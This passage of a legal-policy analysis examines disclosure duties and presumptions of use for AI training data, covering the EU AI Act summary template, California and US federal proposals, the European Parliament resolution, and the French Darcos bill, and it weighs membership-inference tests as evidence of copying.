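Even complete records might prove only that a work was absent from the final training data. A log showing that a filter removed a novel before training would help the developer defeat a claim that it trained on the novel, but would also prove that the developer had a copy. If that copy came from a pirate library, the developer would have to justify having it and could not argue that the copy was used for training.

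## Disclosure duties and presumptions of use

Copyright owners would need to test models less often if developers had to disclose their training data, or if courts presumed that a work was used unless the developer proved otherwise. Legislators in Europe and the United States have tried or proposed both. The disclosure laws now in force mostly cover datasets and websites, so the disclosures rarely show whether a developer used a particular novel. The proposed presumptions would apply to individual works, but neither of the two main European proposals has become law.

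### The European Union's training summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers that put general-purpose AI models (models capable of many different tasks) on the European market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The summary covers every stage of training, but how detailed it is depends on where the text came from.

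| Source of the text | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link |
| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
| Datasets licensed from rights holders | Whether there are any, and whether they hold text, images or other media |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages crawled by or for the provider | Crawler names, collection dates, types of site and the top 10 per cent of domains |

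The provider ranks the domains by how much content it took from each. A large provider that crawled a million domains would list the top 10 per cent, or 100,000. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A national newspaper's website would probably be on the large provider's list, but a small literary site where a novelist had published one story probably would not. Each entry gives only the main domain, such as "example.com", so it shows that the provider used something from the site but doesn't identify the article or book.

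The template treats Common Crawl's archives as public datasets, so a developer that relied on them could name the archive without listing any domains for that part of its data. An owner could look for her website in the archive, but would not know whether the developer had filtered out her pages.

The size threshold can keep the name of a book collection out of the summary. A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of the same type, such as text, that the provider used. If a provider used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. Books3 has 196,640 books, which at 130,000 tokens each would total about 26 billion tokens, or 0.26 per cent of that text. The provider could therefore describe the collection in general terms without naming it. If the provider did name Books3, an author could search a copy for her novel,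 so the summary can occasionally lead to a particular work.

The Commission decided against requiring lists of works because the Act asks only for a summary, which should be "generally comprehensive" but not technically detailed. It also wanted to protect trade secrets, such as the exact mix of sources. For domains that are not on the list, it recommends but does not require that providers tell owners on request whether they used protected content from a given site. Emmanuel Maurel, a member of the French National Assembly, criticised the result in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (2026), his committee report on the French bill discussed below. He argued that the 10 per cent limit has no clear justification and leaves owners unable to find out whether developers used their works.

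The summary is more useful for questions that a membership test is poorly suited to. It gives the period in which the developer crawled the web, which could help a newspaper show that the developer copied its articles after it opted out. If the period spans the opt-out, though, the newspaper would still need the crawl logs. A company that modifies someone else's model must name the original and describe the data it added. That could help a copyright owner work out which company to ask about her book.

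The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary, and may omit information they cannot reasonably recover if they explain why. The AI Office checks whether the summary meets the requirements "without performing a work-by-work assessment", so an author cannot use this procedure to find out whether her novel was in the training data.

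### Disclosure in the United States and the United Kingdom

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, also requires disclosure at the level of datasets. Developers of generative AI systems must post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected the data, and whether any of it is protected by copyright. A large web crawl almost certainly contains copyrighted material, so a novelist cannot learn from that last disclosure whether a model trained on one used her book.

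Another California proposal, AB 412, would require developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used, and to respond when an owner asked about her own material. These duties concern individual works, which is much closer to the level of a copyright claim. The answer she received would depend on how well the developer could search its data for altered or mislabelled copies.

The federal TRAIN Act, a bill Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let a copyright owner obtain a subpoena against an AI developer from a federal court clerk without first suing for infringement. The owner would need a good-faith belief that the developer had trained on her work. The developer would then have to hand over copies of the training material or records identifying the works it used. If it did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied her work unless it proved otherwise.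 A positive result from a document-level test could support the required good-faith belief, even if it was too weak to prove copying at trial.

The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report on training focused on fair use and licensing. It recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention for now. Under current federal law, an American copyright owner who wants information about a particular work's use in training depends mainly on voluntary answers and court-ordered discovery.

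In the United Kingdom, Parliament required the government to report on copyright and AI, including what developers should disclose about their use of works. In its March 2026 report, the government favoured developing best practice on transparency with industry and did not commit to a new statutory duty. British copyright owners therefore have no general right to learn whether a developer used a given book.

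### The European Parliament's proposal

The European Parliament's resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, adopted on 10 March 2026, asks for much more disclosure, including "an itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training". The European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), or another trusted intermediary, could receive the information and notify the owners. With a complete list, an author could look up her novel without testing the model.

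To enforce the duty, the Parliament also wants courts to presume that a developer used a protected work if the developer's transparency obligations "have not been fully complied with". The developer could rebut the presumption by proving it had not used the work. If the owner won, whether through the presumption or other evidence, the developer would also pay the owner's reasonable legal costs.

This trigger depends on the developer's conduct and requires no evidence about the claimant's work. If a developer published no list, the owner of an obscure novel could rely on the presumption without testing anything. A membership test would matter mainly when the developer had published a list and the novel was missing from it. A strong positive result could then be evidence that the list was incomplete, but the claimant would have to show that the result did not come from quotations or from a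 near-duplicate that was on the list.

It is also unclear how to treat a developer's small mistakes. Suppose a developer used a million works but accidentally omitted 100 from its list. It has not fully complied, so on a literal reading a court could wrongly presume that it had used other works as well. The Parliament's explanatory recitals refer to a presumption "under certain conditions", which would allow a narrower rule in the eventual legislation.

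The resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's summary. It asks the European Commission to propose legislation but is not binding. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission did not adopt a presumption. It promised to explore "complementary mechanisms" to give owners the information they need, and to look at ways of strengthening their position when they enforce their rights.

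### The French bill

In France, Senator Laure Darcos and five colleagues introduced a bill in December 2025 that would create a presumption without requiring a list. The Senate adopted an amended version on 8 April 2026. Under the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if a clue related to the AI system's development, deployment or output "rend vraisemblable cette utilisation" (makes this use plausible). The presumption would apply only in civil cases, including those already under way when the law took effect.

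The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, also advises on draft laws. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation* (2026) found no constitutional obstacle to the presumption and concluded that France could adopt it without breaching EU law. Member states may generally set their own rules of evidence, and the bill would not change what counts as infringement. The Conseil suggested replacing "exploited" with "used" to avoid redefining the reproduction right, which EU law governs.

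The presumption would establish use but not infringement. If the developer relied on the text-and-data-mining exception, the judge would still have to decide whether the developer had lawful access to the work and whether the owner had validly opted out. The bill also does not limit "use" to training. If a chatbot reproduced a news article it had found through a web search, its answer could be evidence of use even if the article was not in the training data.

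The bill covers companies that build products on other developers' models as well as the original developers. A start-up that had never trained on a novel could face a claim because of the model inside its product. According to the Conseil d'État, the start-up could bring the model's developer into the case and might avoid all liability. Doing so would still be expensive for a small company, particularly if the developer was abroad.

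The bill is not yet law. By early June, the National Assembly's culture committee had approved the Senate's text unchanged. On 18 November the committee adopted a compromise amendment, as Burnod (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*. The full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day but ran out of time before reaching it, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

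### Whether a test result would be enough

The Conseil d'État's examples of possible clues include technical expert reports, scientific articles, a system's answers, public admissions by developers and facts that emerge in foreign lawsuits. One clue can be enough. The Senate's text does not mention membership tests, but an expert's report on a document-level test could qualify if the result made it plausible that the work was used.

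"Plausible" does not correspond to a fixed probability. In the earlier calculation, a positive result from the basic OLMo 2 document test raised a 10 per cent prior probability of use to 30 per cent. A judge might consider that enough for a presumption, although the claimant would lose under the ordinary American standard. With the weaker reference model that a claimant could realistically obtain, the probability rose only to 13 per cent. It would be hard to argue that such a small increase made use plausible if it was not plausible before the test.

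A high test score on a single ordinary passage should not normally be enough to presume that a developer used the work, since most single-sequence tests do little better than chance. A judge could reasonably presume use from extraction, however, if a model reproduced 1,000 consecutive words from the middle of a novel and no website appeared to have quoted them.

A positive result for a collection would create a harder problem. Suppose a test shows that a developer used about half of a publisher's 100 novels, but not which ones. Each title then has a 50 per cent chance of having been used, which seems plausible enough for the presumption. If the court applied the presumption to every title, it would presume use of about 50 novels that the developer had never used. The developer would have to identify those novels and prove that it had not used them.

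Maurel's report suggests a wider range of clues, including proof that a developer used pirate libraries and a model's memorisation of protected works. Proof of pirate library use is good evidence for books in the library's catalogue, but weak evidence for any others. The report also suggests that output "in the style of" an artist could trigger the presumption, such as images imitating the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. As in the Mosaic case, style is a poor clue to the use of a particular work.

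The proposed *Amendement N° AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) would have raised the threshold from a single clue to a set of consistent and serious clues. A positive document-level test for a novel, together with a record showing that the developer had downloaded an archive containing it, could meet that standard. Scores from 64 passages of the same novel should not count as 64 separate clues, because they are correlated.

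### The case for shifting the burden

The main argument for a presumption is that only the developer has complete records of its training data. A copyright owner has to infer use from a finished model, while a developer with well-organised files can search for the work. The Sénat's explanation of the bill describes this as an imbalance of information that a presumption would correct. The bill's supporters also hope that the threat of litigation will persuade developers to negotiate licences, after talks between owners and AI companies failed to produce a shared solution.

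French copyright law already uses presumptions where direct proof would be difficult. For example, courts presume that the person named on a published work is its author unless someone proves otherwise. Rebutting a presumption of use is usually much harder than showing who wrote a book, because a developer may have to search trillions of tokens to dispute the use of one book.

A presumption of use would also shift the risk of missing records to the developer. At present, a copyright owner may lose her best evidence of copying if a developer deletes a dataset. With a presumption, the developer would lose its best means of proving that it did not use her work, so it would have a reason to keep lists of its sources and hashes of its files. A court would not have to decide whether a deletion was deliberate.

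### Objections

The opinion article *Présomption d'utilisation* (Journal du Net, 2026) argues that the French bill would require developers to prove that they did not use a work, which they cannot do. It also argues that the bill would multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. Maurel replies that developers choose their data and should be able to trace it, as companies in other industries trace their materials. He also doubts that the courts would be overwhelmed, because suing a large AI company is expensive.

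Maurel's reply is stronger for future models than for existing ones. A developer that knows about the rule before training can index its files and record what its filters remove, but one that trained a model in 2021 may no longer have the data and cannot create a reliable record afterward. Because the Senate's version applies to pending cases, it could impose a burden that such a developer had no reason to prepare for. The presumption would be fairer if it covered only models trained after the law took effect, but it would then exclude many of the works now in dispute.

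Developers have a weaker trade secret objection to answering questions about individual works than to publishing a complete list. A full list could show competitors how a developer selects its data, while confirming to one author that it used her novel reveals far less. The European Parliament's resolution states that information about third-party content used in training is not a trade secret under EU law, but also asks the Commission to take trade secrets into account. In a lawsuit, a court-appointed expert could search the developer's files and report only whether the work was there. The Conseil d'État expects French courts to be able to order such examinations while protecting confidential information.

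False claims based on weak tests are a more serious risk. Suppose the owners of 10,000 novels that a developer never used each run one test with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. About 100 will get a positive result. If each owner instead runs 20 independent tests and reports only the best result, the chance of at least one false positive rises to 18 per cent, and about 1,800 owners could claim to have a clue. A developer with a good search system could answer most of these claims at modest cost, but one with incomplete records might have to settle claims over books it had never used.

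Courts could reduce this risk by requiring claimants to disclose every test they ran and to use suitable comparison texts. The Conseil d'État's reading of the bill would allow this, since the judge would weigh all the evidence from both sides and could order further investigation. A weak clue should then have little effect if the developer offers a credible alternative explanation, but it could still decide the case if the developer offers nothing in response.

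Another way to limit false claims is to apply the presumption only when a developer fails to answer, as the TRAIN Act would for developers that ignored a subpoena. Under such a rule, a false positive would normally require the developer to do a search instead of exposing it to a finding of use. In France, *Amendement N° AC5* (Ludmann, 2026) proposed letting authors send a request to a provider whose system had produced content confusingly similar in style to their work.

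A different amendment in the Assemblée nationale's papers would have exempted providers from the presumption if they already met the AI Act's transparency duties. Its sponsors considered additional burdens on such providers disproportionate. But a provider can meet those duties without identifying a single book, so the exemption would remove the presumption where owners most need it. An exemption for developers that answered questions about individual works would fit the bill's purpose better.

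Industry groups also warn about the cost to European companies. The trade association Afnum and the French developer Mistral still opposed the bill in November, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) reports that technology companies warned that some models might leave France but gave no examples. Brussels Signal's *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP's report on AI and copyright* (2026) describes similar objections that the European Parliament's resolution would burden innovators. Smaller developers would probably bear the heaviest burden, because large ones could spread the cost of a search system over many users.

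### Membership tests as an audit method

These official texts neither adopt nor reject membership tests as a method for auditing developers. The AI Office has decided not to check individual works, which rules out any work-by-work audit of the training summaries, whether by testing the model or searching the data. That decision does not prevent an owner from presenting a test in court. The Conseil d'État comes closest to accepting such evidence, but it was describing what a French judge might consider and did not assess the reliability of any test.

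Privacy regulators have used membership inference for a different purpose. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, listed it among the attacks to consider when assessing whether a model is anonymous. In that assessment, a successful attack is evidence that the model may reveal personal data.

The European Parliament has shown more interest in watermarks that owners place in their works. Its resolution suggests requiring developers to preserve them and provide tools for finding them in training data. Searching the data would be much more sensitive than testing the finished model, because a search could find a watermark that appeared only once. But it would still depend on the developer keeping the data and making all of it available.
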